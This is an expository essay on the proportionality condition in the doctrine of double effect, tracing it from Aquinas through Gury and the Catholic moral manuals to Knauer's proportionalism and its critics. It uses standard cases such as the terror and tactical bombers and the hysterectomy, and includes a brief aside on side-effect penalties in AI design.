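# The proportionality condition of double effect and the value judgment in permitting side effects

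## What does double effect permit, and on what conditions?

The doctrine of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even though they may not cause that harm on purpose. Catholic theologians developed it over several centuries, starting, on the usual reading, from Thomas Aquinas's remarks on killing in self-defence. Secular philosophers, doctors and judges now appeal to it as well. Most of the cases concern death in war, in surgery during pregnancy, or in the care of the dying.

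A pregnant woman has cancer of the uterus. The fetus is too young to live outside the womb, and she cannot safely wait until it is older. The surgeon knows that removing the uterus will save the woman and kill the fetus. Double effect permits the operation. Removing a cancerous organ is not wrong in itself, the surgeon wants to cure the woman, and the death of the fetus contributes nothing to the cure. Saving her life is also a grave enough reason to operate. If instead the pregnancy itself were killing her, and a doctor could save her only by an abortion, one life would again be saved and one lost. But Catholic theologians forbid this operation, because the doctor would kill the fetus as the means of saving the mother.

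Catholic hospitals in the United States work under this distinction today. Their rulebook is the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025). Directive 47 allows treatment that will kill the fetus if the treatment's direct purpose is to cure a "proportionately serious" condition of the mother and doctors cannot safely postpone it until the fetus is viable. Directive 45 rules out abortion "whether chosen for its own sake or for a further end".

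### The four conditions

Theologians and philosophers often quote the wording of the Jesuit Joseph Mangan, whose 1949 paper *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* set out four conditions that an act must meet at the same time. Mangan also translated the reasons that an earlier Jesuit, J. P. Gury, had given for each condition in a widely used nineteenth-century textbook.

1. "The action in itself from its very object be good or at least indifferent." Leave the bad result aside and look at what the person is doing: operating, giving a painkiller, bombing an arms factory. If that is already wrong, a good outcome will not rescue it. Gury's reason is simply that an evil act is a fault in whoever does it.
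2. "The good effect and not the evil effect be intended." The agent must not be after the harm. A surgeon who removed the uterus because she wanted the fetus dead would fail here, even if an onlooker saw exactly the same operation.
3. "The good effect be not produced by means of the evil effect." The good must not come about through the harm. Gury argued that someone who can reach the good only by way of an evil has to will the evil, and that one may never do evil for the sake of good, however slight the evil. He drew the strict conclusion that one may not tell a lie even to save a man's life.
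4. "There be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect." The good at stake must be serious enough to justify accepting the harm. Gury appealed to fairness: people owe it to their neighbours to keep harm from them when they can do so without a proportionately serious loss to themselves.

Conditions 2 and 3 together form an intention test, which requires that the harm be neither the agent's goal nor a means to it. Condition 4 is the proportionality condition.

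The intention test depends on telling apart an end, a means and a side effect. Philippa Foot (1967) explains the distinction in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. An end is what a person aims at, a means is whatever the person aims at for the sake of that end, and a side effect is a result the person foresees but does not aim at in either way. Regretting a means does not turn it into a side effect. People who lock up a dangerous man for their own safety may be sorry that they have to, but they still intend his confinement. Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, adds that a case counts as double effect only if the agent actually foresees the harm, and that a general awareness that something might go wrong is not enough.

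A rough way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the agent's plan would still work if the victim were not there. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) described a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up one healthy young man for his organs. Without the young man, the surgeon could save nobody, so the surgeon is using him as a means. In the cancer case, the surgeon needs nothing from the fetus. Thomson thought this test too simple to determine what an agent may do. She imagined a bystander who can turn a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will come round and hit five people unless the body of one heavy man on the loop stops it. The bystander needs the man to be there, but Thomson still thought that turning the trolley was permissible.

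Writers also disagree about whether the four conditions are necessary for an act to be permissible, sufficient, or both. Noia (2017), in *The Principle of Double Effect within Catholic Moral Theology*, reads Mangan as treating them as necessary, so that an act with a bad effect is permissible only if it meets every one. If the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, an act that fails one of them may still be permissible on some other ground. Mangan warned that the principle is no "inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and admitted that moralists frequently reach opposite conclusions about identical cases.

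### The standard pairs

Philosophers usually argue about double effect by way of paired cases. In each pair the outcomes are roughly equal and the agents' intentions differ.

The least disputed pair of cases comes from war. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will kill civilians living nearby. Suppose that both kill the same number, with the same certainty. The terror bomber needs the deaths to demoralise the enemy, whereas the tactical bomber would succeed just as well if the houses were empty. Most people who consider the pair condemn the terror bomber and accept the tactical one, provided that the target is important enough to justify the deaths.

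Foot reports a harsher variant of the hysterectomy and abortion cases described above, in which a woman in labour will die unless the surgeon crushes the child's skull. As she describes it, Catholic teaching forbids this and requires the surgeon to let the mother die. She notes that non-Catholics have reacted bitterly to the distinction, asking why the method should matter if a doctor may bring about the death of the fetus at all.

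A third pair of cases comes from the care of the dying. One doctor gives a terminally ill patient a large dose of morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that the patient will die sooner. Another gives the same dose in order to kill. Noia quotes the Catholic Catechism, which accepts painkillers even at the risk of shortening life so long as nobody wills the death "as either an end or a means". However, the medical premise that relieving pain with morphine hastens death is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that opioids in carefully adjusted doses rarely slow a patient's breathing, and specialists in palliative care do not dispute this. Doctors and families who believe the myth may leave pain undertreated. The pair is still useful as a thought experiment about a drug that would shorten life.

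In Foot's original version of the trolley case, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. In both versions, turning the trolley kills the one man, but the five would be saved even if he jumped clear. In the contrasting case, a bystander pushes a man from a bridge into the path of the trolley so that his body stops it before it reaches the five. Many people would allow turning the trolley but forbid pushing the man, and double effect seems to explain why.

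Double effect may not be the right explanation of these cases. Foot thought that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, and that this difference sorts her cases better than intention does. Thomson replied that her bystander does the five no harm by standing still, so Foot's principle implies that he ought to leave the switch alone. She rejected that conclusion in 1985 but had accepted it by 2008. Some defenders of double effect who take the ban on killing as absolute also deny that the doctrine permits turning the trolley.

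### An absolute ban or a higher bar

The Catholic tradition absolutely forbids intentionally killing an innocent person. An absolute ban needs a principle like double effect. If it covered every act that causes an innocent death, it would rule out risky surgery and almost any war, since nearly all wars endanger non-combatants. Theologians kept the ban absolute by limiting it to intended deaths, and the four conditions of double effect determine when a person may accept unintended ones.

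Secular versions are usually weaker. On these versions, a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify the same harm as a means. Suppose saving five lives is reason enough to cause one death as a side effect. On the Catholic version, no number of lives saved would justify killing one innocent person as a means. On a secular version, saving five may not justify it, but saving five thousand might. The philosopher Warren Quinn took the secular line in his revision of the doctrine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He held that harm needs more benefit to offset it when it comes to people because an agent deliberately makes use of them than when it comes to them incidentally.

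This changes when a judgment of proportion is needed. A Catholic moralist who finds that a doctor intends an innocent patient's death can condemn the act without weighing the harm against the good. A secular defender of the doctrine still has to weigh them and say how much stronger the justification must be for intended harm than for a side effect.

Harms short of death also complicate the Catholic version. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg removes it as the means of saving the patient, and hardly anyone objects. Taken literally, Mangan's third condition seems to forbid this. The American bishops cover such operations in a separate rule, Directive 30, which lets doctors remove one part of the body for the sake of the whole if there is no other reasonable treatment, the procedure is reasonably sure to work, and its benefits are proportionate to its burdens.

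### Unintended harm can still be wrong

Double effect permits an unintended harm only when there is a grave enough reason to accept it, though it is commonly misread as excusing any harm that nobody meant. Suppose a doctor treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor wants only to relieve the pain, and the patient's death is not the means of relieving it. The doctor passes the intention test but has still done something appalling, because relief from kidney stones is nowhere near a grave enough reason to accept a death. The doctor in the standard pair gives the same drug with the same aim to someone already dying in severe pain. While the bombers do equal damage with different aims, these two doctors share an aim and differ in how strong a reason each has to accept the death.

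Foot compared a real crime with an imaginary one. In the real case, merchants sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and a number of innocent people died. In the imaginary case, gravediggers who are short of work pass on the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths because they need them to get work, while the merchants could truthfully say that they did not plan for anyone to die. Foot regarded both as murderers, and thought that supporters of double effect need not consider the merchants any less wicked. Earning a living cannot justify killing innocent people, whether as a means or as a side effect.

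Most careful versions of the doctrine add a duty to keep the harm as small as possible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to reduce it by taking extra risks themselves or giving up some of the benefit. The customary law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians and to warn them unless circumstances prevent it, though philosophers who discuss the tactical bomber hardly ever mention a warning.

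Some supporters of the doctrine have also been drawn to this misreading. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought the line between intended and foreseen effects was essential, but First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* recounts that she blamed "double-think about double-effect" for the lack of concern among Catholics about the killing of innocent people in war. The 2009 edition of the American bishops' rule on pain relief, which Noia quotes, let doctors give a dying patient drugs that might shorten life so long as "the intent is not to hasten death". The 2025 edition guards against relying on intention alone by also requiring that the dose be therapeutic.

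### The same question in AI design

Designers of AI systems face a version of this problem. A system that pursues a goal changes other things on the way, and its designers want it to leave those things alone without having to list everything people value. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave the toy example of a machine that has to cross a room where the direct path runs through a vase. She called the broken vase a side effect because the machine could have gone round it. (Moralists also count unavoidable harms, such as the death of the fetus in the cancer case.) One proposed remedy is to penalize the system using an impact measure, a number for how much its action changes the world. An impact measure is value-agnostic if its definition contains no information about what people value. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that a butterfly's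 wingbeat may alter the weather all over the Earth a year later, and so may a machine that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city, but people care about only one of these. Krakovna answered that an impact measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful.

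## What did Aquinas and the moral manuals mean by proportion?

Writers on double effect have used the word "proportionate" for different comparisons. Brian Johnstone (1985), in *The Meaning of Proportionate Reason in Contemporary Moral Theology*, distinguished them by what each writer compared. Thomas Aquinas compared the force a person uses with the purpose it serves. In the moral manuals, the Catholic textbooks that fixed the four conditions, the comparison is between an act's good effects and its bad ones. One can mostly tell from the facts whether someone used more force than she needed, but to tell whether some good outweighs a death, one also has to know what each is worth.

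### Aquinas on necessary force

Aquinas discusses proportion in *Homicide*, question 64 in the part of his thirteenth-century *Summa theologiae* that deals with particular virtues and vices. In its seventh article he considers whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. He argues that an act of defence can have two effects, saving the defender and killing the attacker. An act's moral character comes from what the agent intends, and this defender intends only to stay alive, which is natural for any creature. But despite her good intention, the act can still be wrong "if it is not proportionate to the end". Aquinas explains in his next sentence that she may repel violence with moderation but must not use more than she needs.

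Proportion here is a fit between an act and its end. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer*, gives the example of a defender who could push her attacker away. If she slashes him with a knife instead, she saves herself but does avoidable harm. Against an attacker in armour, even a sword might be proportionate. The Catechism of the Catholic Church still quotes Aquinas's rule about necessary violence in its teaching on self-defence.

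Writers disagree about why unnecessary force is wrong. Johnstone thinks that violence beyond what defence requires is a different act, an attack on the other person rather than defence. Kaczor thinks the defender is at fault only because she causes harm she could and should have avoided. Cataldo treats excessive force as evidence that she intended the death. If Johnstone or Cataldo is right, Aquinas's test of proportion mainly helps to establish what the act is and what the agent intends, which the manuals dealt with under the other three conditions. If Kaczor is right, the test adds a separate requirement, close to the duty to keep side effects as small as possible.

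Even the test of necessary force requires some value judgment. Part of the difficulty in applying it is factual. Rovie (2006), in *Reevaluating The Historical Evolution of Double Effect*, points out that it is often unclear how much force will stop an attack, and that shooting to kill may look like the best way to survive. But anyone who calls a shove less violent than a stab is also ranking harms, and this ranking is easy only because both are injuries to the same person. A defender who could escape either by breaking her attacker's arm or by setting fire to a neighbour's barn would have to judge which was worse.

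Aquinas also considers whether a defender who uses no more force than necessary should instead let herself be killed to spare her attacker. He replies that she has no duty to do so, because a person is more bound to provide for her own life than for someone else's. Johnstone traces this preference to what Aquinas calls the order of charity. People love themselves for their own share in God's goodness, and love their neighbours as companions in it, so a person may put herself first. The argument does not depend on her life being more valuable than the attacker's. Peter Knauer, who later tried to reduce double effect to proportion alone, leaves this step out of his analysis of the passage. Mangan counts the preference for one's own life, together with the rule about necessary force, as Aquinas's version of the fourth condition.

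Aquinas could have weighed the two deaths, since he compares goods in *Homicide*, but he does not call the comparison proportion. Two articles before the one on self-defence, he argues that someone who kills himself to escape the miseries of life accepts a greater evil to avoid a lesser one. In the article on self-defence, he cites the biblical law that clears a householder who fatally wounds a burglar, and reasons that a person has even more right to defend her life than her house.

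Some comparison of the good and bad effects is hard to avoid. Suppose a doctor treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, and no smaller dose would have stopped the pain. The doctor passes a test of necessary force, so one can condemn the dose only by comparing the relief with the death.

### Gury and the duty to hold back

Gury, the Jesuit whose reasons for the four conditions Mangan translated, included a comparison of effects in the fourth condition itself. Julia Fleming (2013), in *Jean Pierre Gury's Sources*, cites a count of forty-three editions of Gury's *Compendium theologiae moralis* between 1850 and 1890. Modern writers have usually quoted from an 1874 edition. In Mangan's translation, a reason is proportionately serious if the agent "would not be obliged by any virtue", such as justice or charity, to refrain from acting. Gury bases this on a rule of fairness that excuses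 people from sparing a neighbour harm if they would suffer a proportionately serious loss by doing so.

Suppose a landlord learns that the noise of his building work keeps a sick tenant awake. If he can easily put the work off for a week, he should. If the delay would ruin him, he may carry on. He must weigh the harm to the tenant against what he would lose by preventing it. Kaczor notes that this leaves the agent some personal prerogative, because nobody has to bring about the greatest good overall at grave loss to herself. Aquinas also let people put themselves first, but in a separate step, after he had dealt with proportion.

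The 1874 wording is a weak definition because it uses "proportionately" to explain what a proportionate reason is and leaves the reader to work out what justice and charity require. Germain Grisez, a Catholic moral theologian, thought that such moral requirements should come first. In *Christian Moral Principles* (1983) he argued that sound moralists use moral standards to decide what is proportionate. Johnstone reports that elsewhere Grisez preferred the phrase "morally acceptable reason", which makes the moral judgment explicit but gives even less guidance. If Grisez is right, people who call a reason proportionate are reporting a moral judgment they have already made on other grounds.

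### When did the weighing begin?

Twentieth-century manualists dropped the reference to virtue. The Jesuit Gerald Kelly, writing on medical ethics in 1949, required a good effect "sufficiently important to balance or outweigh the harmful effect". Joseph Mausbach and Gustav Ermecke, in a German manual of 1954, required a personal or general value that outweighs the bad consequence. In these formulas the agent's own loss no longer has a special role. Some present-day versions combine this weighing with Aquinas's test. In Rovie's summary of the standard doctrine, for example, the good result must be desirable enough to balance the bad one, and the agent must also avoid unreasonable excess.

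Kaczor argues that the emphasis on weighing "came quite late in the tradition". As evidence, he quotes Kelly and the two Germans and contrasts their wording with Gury's 1874 text.

Fleming's study makes that date hard to accept. She found that the fourth condition in Gury's first edition, published in 1850, requires that the good effect "at least compensates for the bad". Joseph Carrière, who taught at a Paris seminary, had published an almost identical phrase eleven years earlier. Gury also cited the Dominican Charles Billuart, who died in 1757. Billuart held that a person must avoid causing a bad effect that outweighs the good one, but he thought the situation different when the good effect is at least equal to the bad. So theologians were weighing effects some two centuries before Kelly.

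The weighing seems to come before the language of virtue in Gury's manual. In the 1868 edition, Johnstone found an explanation that depends entirely on measuring the good against the evil. On this account, if the good does not cover the evil, some evil is left over, and an agent who goes ahead must be willing that evil for itself. Accepting a disproportionate side effect therefore becomes a kind of bad intention. The appeal to virtue appears in the 1874 edition, and Johnstone supposes that Gury had become dissatisfied with measuring. But Gury had died in 1866. So the words that Kaczor takes for Gury's own view may be an editor's, though Fleming did not see every edition from Gury's lifetime, and an earlier source is possible.

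Mangan traces the comparison of effects back further. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, one of a group of theologians known as the Salmanticenses, required a "proportionately serious good effect". Early in the sixteenth century Cardinal Cajetan, commenting on Aquinas's article, had found due proportion between the defence of one's life and the death of the attacker. He said the same about the defence of one's property and the death of a thief, though Mangan thinks this second case needs further distinctions. Cajetan argued that people have a special responsibility for what is their own, even though they should love a thief's eternal welfare more than their possessions. Because this argument does not depend on the property being worth more than the thief, it shows that two effects can be compared without asking which is worth more.

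Part of Kaczor's thesis survives. Fleming agrees with him that Aquinas matched an act to its end, whereas Gury matched a good effect to a bad one. Kaczor could also say that only the late manualists relied on weighing alone. Billuart left room for considerations of charity, and the Salmanticenses relied on a prudent person's judgment of what would be a grave inconvenience. But Gury's 1850 condition counts against even this narrower claim, because it requires compensation and does not mention virtue.

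Fleming's reconstruction also shows how the two wordings are related. The theologians Gury drew on taught that a person is answerable for a bad effect if she foresaw it, could have avoided it, and had a duty to avoid it. Billuart determined when that duty exists largely by comparing the effects. On this account, weighing began as a way to find out what duty requires. Gury's 1850 condition was meant to answer that question about duty, and the 1874 text returns to it.

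### One defender and five attackers

Kaczor thinks cases with several attackers show that Aquinas was far from weighing good effects against bad ones. Suppose five people try to kill an innocent woman, and she can save herself only with a weapon that will kill all five.

For Aquinas, the number of attackers matters only if it changes how much force the defender needs. If a woman can save her life only by using a weapon, that force fits its purpose. She is more bound to look after her own life than her attackers' lives, so she has no duty to give hers up. She may defend herself, and Kaczor thinks Aquinas would say the same if there were five hundred attackers.

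Gury's 1874 text probably supports the same verdict. It requires the woman to prevent harm to the five if she can do so without a proportionately serious loss to herself, but she would lose her life. Someone might object that one death is not a serious loss in proportion to five, and the text provides no scale for settling the question. Kaczor reads the text as protecting her.

A woman attacked by five people might be able to save her life only by killing them all. If the good effect has to outweigh the bad, and every life counts the same, she has to let them kill her. Billuart used self-defence to illustrate a good effect at least equal to the bad one. His illustration works when one life is weighed against one other, but not when it is weighed against five.

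Kaczor argues that even if an innocent life counted for more than an attacker's, the woman's right to defend herself would still shrink as the number of attackers, and the danger to her, grew. If her life were worth ten of theirs, she could fight off ten attackers but would have to surrender to eleven.

Kaczor gives two more arguments that Aquinas was not weighing outcomes. First, Aquinas admired Christ's nonviolent example and thought it better, other things being equal, not to use violence even at the risk of one's own life, so a duty to choose the greater good would forbid violent self-defence. Second, nobody thinks a childless woman must spare a murderous attacker because his children would suffer from his death.

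The later manualists can avoid this problem because the formulas that Kaczor quotes from Kelly and from Mausbach and Ermecke do not require one to count lives equally or to count only lives. A manualist could add the security of innocent people, or the injustice of the attack, to the woman's side of the balance. But her permission to fight would then depend on this further judgment about what matters, not on the count of lives.

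The case also favours Aquinas because the people who die are attackers. Most standard examples of double effect involve innocent victims. Suppose a tactical bomber can destroy a small arms depot only with a bomb that will also flatten the surrounding streets. The bomb is no larger than the purpose requires, whether it kills five civilians or five thousand, yet most people who accept tactical bombing would think the number matters. Aquinas did not apply his reasoning about attackers to bystanders either. In the second article of *Homicide* he says the wicked should be left alive when killing them would unavoidably kill good people too.

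### How strong a reason does a harm require?

The manualists knew that a reason good enough for a slight harm may not be good enough for a grave one. Cataldo lists five standards that they generally used to decide how serious a reason an agent needs. The standards are easiest to follow in a case that Billuart discussed. According to Fleming, Billuart thought that a person under threat of death may not break down a wall for a robber, but may in some circumstances carry off goods that the robber has already stolen. The side effect is the owner's loss. The details of the robbery below are invented.

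| The agent needs a stronger reason... | In the robbery | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| the worse the effect is | The owner loses his savings, not an old bicycle | Value |
| the more the effect depends on the act | The robber could not move the goods alone | Fact |
| the more closely the act leads to the effect | The victim of the threat loads the van instead of just opening a gate | Mostly fact |
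| the more certain the effect is | There is no chance that the police will stop the van | Fact |
| the stronger the agent's duty to prevent the effect | The person under threat is the owner's paid guard, not a stranger | Value |

An observer could find out whether the robber needed help, how many steps lay between the help and the loss, and how likely the loss was, without having any opinion about theft. People could still argue to some extent over how many steps make a cause remote. But two people who agree on every fact about the robbery may still disagree about how bad the loss was and how strong the duty to prevent it was.

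Earlier lists also mix facts and values. The Salmanticenses, as Mangan quotes them, also asked how many ways there would be to prevent the harm once the agent had acted, which is a factual question. But they made the moral claim that justice binds people more strictly than the other virtues, so a need great enough to excuse causing scandal might not excuse causing a death. Billuart likewise required a stronger reason for an injustice to a third party than for a sin against a virtue such as temperance. The 1874 edition of Gury includes the agent's right to perform the act, which is also a moral question.

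The manualists listed factors that call for a stronger reason, such as a more certain harm, but did not specify how much stronger the reason must be. Billuart and the Salmanticenses denied that any general rule could settle every case, and the Salmanticenses sent readers with a particular problem to specialists. Their denial would also apply to the rule an economist might use, which is to multiply the badness of the harm by its probability.

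All five of Cataldo's standards concern the harm and the agent's connection with it. None measures the good that the agent hopes to achieve. Even if the person under threat could use the table to work out exactly how serious a reason he needed, he would still have to judge whether his reason was that serious. The answer might be different if the robber had threatened him with a beating instead of death.

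## Can proportionate reason replace the other three conditions?

The moral manuals listed proportionate reason as one of four conditions. In 1965 Peter Knauer, a German Jesuit, argued in an article in French that proportionate reason was the only one needed. In the English version, *The Hermeneutic Function of the Principle of Double Effect* (1967), he complained that double effect, as the textbooks presented it, seemed useful only for hair-splitting, when in reality it was "the fundamental principle of all morality".

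His article started the movement called proportionalism. Proportionalists hold that causing premoral evil is wrong only when no proportionate reason justifies it. Premoral evil, which some of them call ontic evil, is a loss such as death, pain or damage, considered before judging whether causing it was wrong. Melchin (1990) writes in *Revisionists, Deontologists, and the Structure of Moral Understanding* that within 25 years most Catholic moral theologians in Europe and North America had rejected the traditional form of double effect. In *Proportionalism*, a defence of the movement, Vacek (1985) suggests that the Church's 1968 encyclical against contraception helped the movement grow, because the dispute over the pill was also about how to reason morally.

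### From four conditions to one

Knauer first claimed that choosing one value always means giving up another, so every act involves some premoral evil and double effect applies to every act. Kaczor notes that Knauer later relied on a weaker premise, that nobody does wrong without causing or allowing some harm, or at least expecting to. This is enough for Knauer's purpose because it still brings every possible wrong under the principle.

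In a 1980 German article, Knauer went through the traditional conditions. One requires that the act not be wrong in itself. But people apply double effect to find out whether an act is wrong, so they cannot assume the answer at the start. If the condition means only that the agent must seek some premoral good, everyone meets it. Another condition forbids using the harm as a means. Since a person who uses a harm as a means intends it, Knauer treated this condition as part of the general ban on intending harm. He then claimed that a person intends a harm, in the morally relevant sense, only if no proportionate reason excuses it. So nobody can tell whether an agent has broken the ban on intending harm without first asking whether the reason was good enough, which leaves only the proportionality condition.

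People often intend harms, in the ordinary sense of "intend", for excellent reasons. Knauer therefore distinguished what a person intends psychologically from what she intends morally. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg removes it on purpose, so psychologically she intends its loss. But saving the patient's life is a proportionate reason, so morally she intends only to remove a threat to his health. In *Ethikbegründung heute* (2013), Knauer called the operation saving a life if the surgeon has such a reason and mutilation if she does not.

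Knauer's single rule covers both the gangrenous leg and the cancerous uterus, which gives him an advantage over Mangan, whose ban on harmful means is hard to reconcile with amputation. Knauer also thought that moralists had stretched the old conditions to reach verdicts they already accepted. His example, as Melchin describes it, is a man who jumps from a high window to escape a fire. Moralists who permitted this had treated the jump as the act and the fatal fall as its indirect effect. Knauer agreed that the man may jump but thought it artificial to separate jumping out of the window from hitting the ground.

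### Acts that defeat their own purpose

Whether proportionate reason can replace the other conditions depends on what makes a reason proportionate. Knauer explained this with the German word *Raubbau*, which means exploiting a resource so heavily that one ruins it. Loggers who strip a rainforest for profit destroy the source of their profit. Similarly, an act lacks a proportionate reason if it undermines, in the long run and on the whole, the value the agent seeks. A student who never rests will learn less. An insurance company that persuades its customers to go without prescriptions for three months will pay more later for the illnesses they neglected.

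The agent's own long-term gain is not enough for a proportionate reason, because the formula that Ziegler quotes from the 1980 article requires the agent to describe the value universally. Deinhammer (2025), who defends a similar test in *Kritische Naturrechtsethik in der Kritik*, gives the example of people who pursue prosperity by destroying what others live on. They undermine prosperity even if they stay rich themselves. He also admits that Knauer introduced this universal standpoint rather abruptly and that it cannot be derived from double effect. It is certainly absent from Gury's 1874 text, which let people give some priority to their own losses. Knauer therefore changed the proportionality condition as well as removing the other three.

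Knauer hoped that his test would spare people from comparing different goods, which he thought impossible. Yet he defended road traffic, despite the deaths it causes, by arguing that abolishing it would kill more people, for example by starvation. Kaczor points out that this compares one set of effects with another. The comparison looks easy because there are deaths on both sides. In *Catholic Ethics*, a 1981 critique, John Connery replied that slower traffic would also mean lost revenue and jobs, and that one cannot convert all these losses into deaths.

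The test works less well when the harm and the benefit are of different kinds. In the earlier case, a doctor relieves the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. A dead patient feels no pain, so if the doctor is seeking freedom from pain, the dose does not undermine that value. Knauer could say that the doctor is really seeking the patient's well-being, which the dose destroys. But then his verdict depends on how he describes the value, and he can choose the right description only by judging what matters to a patient.

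Deinhammer's version also bans damaging other values unnecessarily. This rules out a case of Knauer's, in which someone throws stones about on a mountain and may hit people on the paths below. It does not rule out the kidney stones case if no smaller dose would stop the pain. Deinhammer also asks agents to notice how values depend on one another, and a patient has to be alive to enjoy relief. But that is just as true of a dying patient in severe pain, whose doctor, in the standard example, may accept an earlier death. The difference between the two cases lies in how bad the pain is and how much life the patient would lose, and the test of self-defeat takes neither into account.

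### Janssens, McCormick and Schüller

Most of Knauer's followers accepted the comparison of goods that he had tried to avoid. The Belgian theologian Louis Janssens wrote that "wherever ontic evil can be lessened it must be lessened". He thought that when goods conflict, people should choose the option that shows they prefer the lesser premoral evil. This is much more demanding than Knauer's test. Suppose a charity can run either of two clinics. Neither would defeat its own purpose, but one would prevent slightly more illness. Knauer's test allows the charity to run either clinic, while Janssens's principle seems to require the one that prevents more illness.

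Proportionalists disagreed about whether people have a duty to maximise good or minimise evil. Kaczor thinks most of them accepted this duty. Vacek denies that they are committed to it, and cites Richard McCormick, the Jesuit who did most to defend the movement in the United States. McCormick held that a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades but may also run. This is hard to reconcile with the criterion Vacek adopts, that an act must produce at least as great a balance of good over evil as any alternative. If the soldier runs and the grenade kills several of his comrades, running hardly seems to produce the best balance available, unless his own safety counts for much more than theirs.

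In his 1973 lecture *Ambiguity in Moral Choice*, McCormick set three requirements for a proportionate reason. The value at stake must be at least equal to the one sacrificed, there must be no less harmful way to protect it here and now, and the way of protecting it must not undermine it in the long run. The first is a comparison of values like the one in Gury's first edition, the second is a rule of necessity like Aquinas's, and the third is Knauer's test. Only the first clearly rules out the lethal dose for kidney stones. McCormick gave no scale for deciding when two values are equal, so the agent must judge this herself.

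Bruno Schüller, a German Jesuit, went further than Knauer on intention. He accepted that intending a death and foreseeing it are different, but denied that the difference matters morally when the result is a premoral evil such as death or pain. He made an exception for another person's sin, which is a moral evil. Suppose one shopkeeper opens a self-service counter and foresees that some customers will steal. Another leaves cash out because he wants an assistant to steal it, so that he can dismiss her. Schüller would consider this difference morally important, because wanting another person to do wrong shows a bad attitude to morality itself.

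If Schüller is right, intending the deaths does not in itself make the terror bomber worse than the tactical bomber. When both kill the same number of people for the same military gain, a proportionalist who wants to condemn only the terror bomber has to find some other difference between them. He might argue, for instance, that terror bombing makes later wars more brutal. But most people condemn the terror bomber without first considering the effect on later wars.

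### Can a good reason change what someone intends?

Knauer claimed support from Aquinas's article on self-defence. Cavanaugh (1995), in *Aquinas and the Historical Roots of Proportionalism*, objects that the article contradicts Knauer. In Aquinas's view, a defender who wants only to save her life can still use too much force. Knauer cannot describe her this way, because on his account using excessive force is enough to make the harm intended.

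Cavanaugh also thinks that Knauer misunderstands what intention is. People intend their ends and the means they choose when working out how to achieve them. Whether a bomber intended civilian deaths depends on whether he chose them as a way of breaking morale, not on how much good the raid did. People also intend many things that harm nobody, such as catching a train, and a definition that depends on weighing good against harm cannot explain what intention is in those cases.

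Deinhammer defends the split between psychological and moral intention with the case of a bystander who, as a last resort, kills a mentally ill gunman who is about to start shooting and is not responsible for his actions. Deinhammer argues that the bystander psychologically intends to kill him but does not morally intend his death, because killing him protects human life on the whole. He adds that the Austrian criminal code treats people as acting intentionally if they seriously think a result possible and accept it. So lawyers do sometimes count a foreseen harm as intended, but Knauer needs the converse claim, that a harm someone brings about on purpose is not intended if the reason for it is good enough. The Austrian rule does not support that claim, and it would be simpler to say that the bystander intended the death and was right to.

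According to Cavanaugh, McCormick thought that Knauer had emptied the word "intention" of meaning, and held instead that people may intentionally do evil for a great enough good. McCormick therefore escapes the objection, as Schüller does, but neither can reduce the conditions to one as directly as Knauer did. Knauer had argued that the proportionality condition already contained the intention test, whereas Schüller and McCormick have to argue that the test does not matter.

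Each side has accused the other of assuming the answer to that question. Joseph Boyle, an ally of Germain Grisez, argued that a doctor who intends to kill a fetus sets himself against the good of life. McCormick replied that Boyle had assumed, rather than proved, that this doctor's attitude differs from that of a doctor who only permits a death he fully foresees. The reply is fair, but it does not show that the two doctors' attitudes are the same. Most people's verdicts on the two bombers count in Boyle's favour, though people may reach them for reasons other than intention.

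### What becomes of absolute rules?

Connery mainly objected that every moral rule would now have an unstated exception, "unless there is a proportionate reason". A rule against killing innocent people would describe only a premoral evil. To make the rule absolute, someone would have to foresee every possible combination of act, purpose and circumstances, and rule out a proportionate reason in each. The proportionalist Josef Fuchs agreed that nobody can do this.

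Connery uses a case from Aquinas to show how the old kind of rule worked. A pregnant woman is dying, and her child will die unbaptised unless someone cuts it out of her womb, which will kill her. Aquinas answered that nobody may kill the mother to baptise the child, even though he believed that the child's eternal life was at stake and the mother had little time left to live. If he had been weighing goods, he could hardly have found a stronger reason to operate.

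Vacek replies that proportionalists weigh not only results but also honesty, loyalty, justice and what a person becomes by acting. If a surgeon cuts up one healthy man to save five patients, he would therefore count the fact that she becomes a killer against her act. This lets a proportionalist reach the usual verdict that she acts wrongly. But the verdict depends on how much weight the proportionalist gives to becoming a killer, and that weight may have to be greater if the surgeon could save five thousand. Someone who accepts the absolute rule does not have to decide how much weight to give it.

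The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey wanted to keep rules firm by building legitimate exceptions into them. "Do not kill" becomes "do not directly kill the innocent", and a soldier who shoots an enemy in a just war has not broken it. Vacek answers that no list of exceptions can cover everything that might matter in a particular case. He accepts that some evils are so monstrous that one can hardly imagine a reason for them, and calls the rules against these "virtually exceptionless". Connery concedes that the Church could adopt proportionalism and still condemn abortion and adultery without exception, by saying that no proportionate reason for them ever exists. His worry in practice is that the harder a rule is to keep, the more tempted people in trouble will be to treat the hardship itself as a proportionate reason.

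### Who has to do the weighing?

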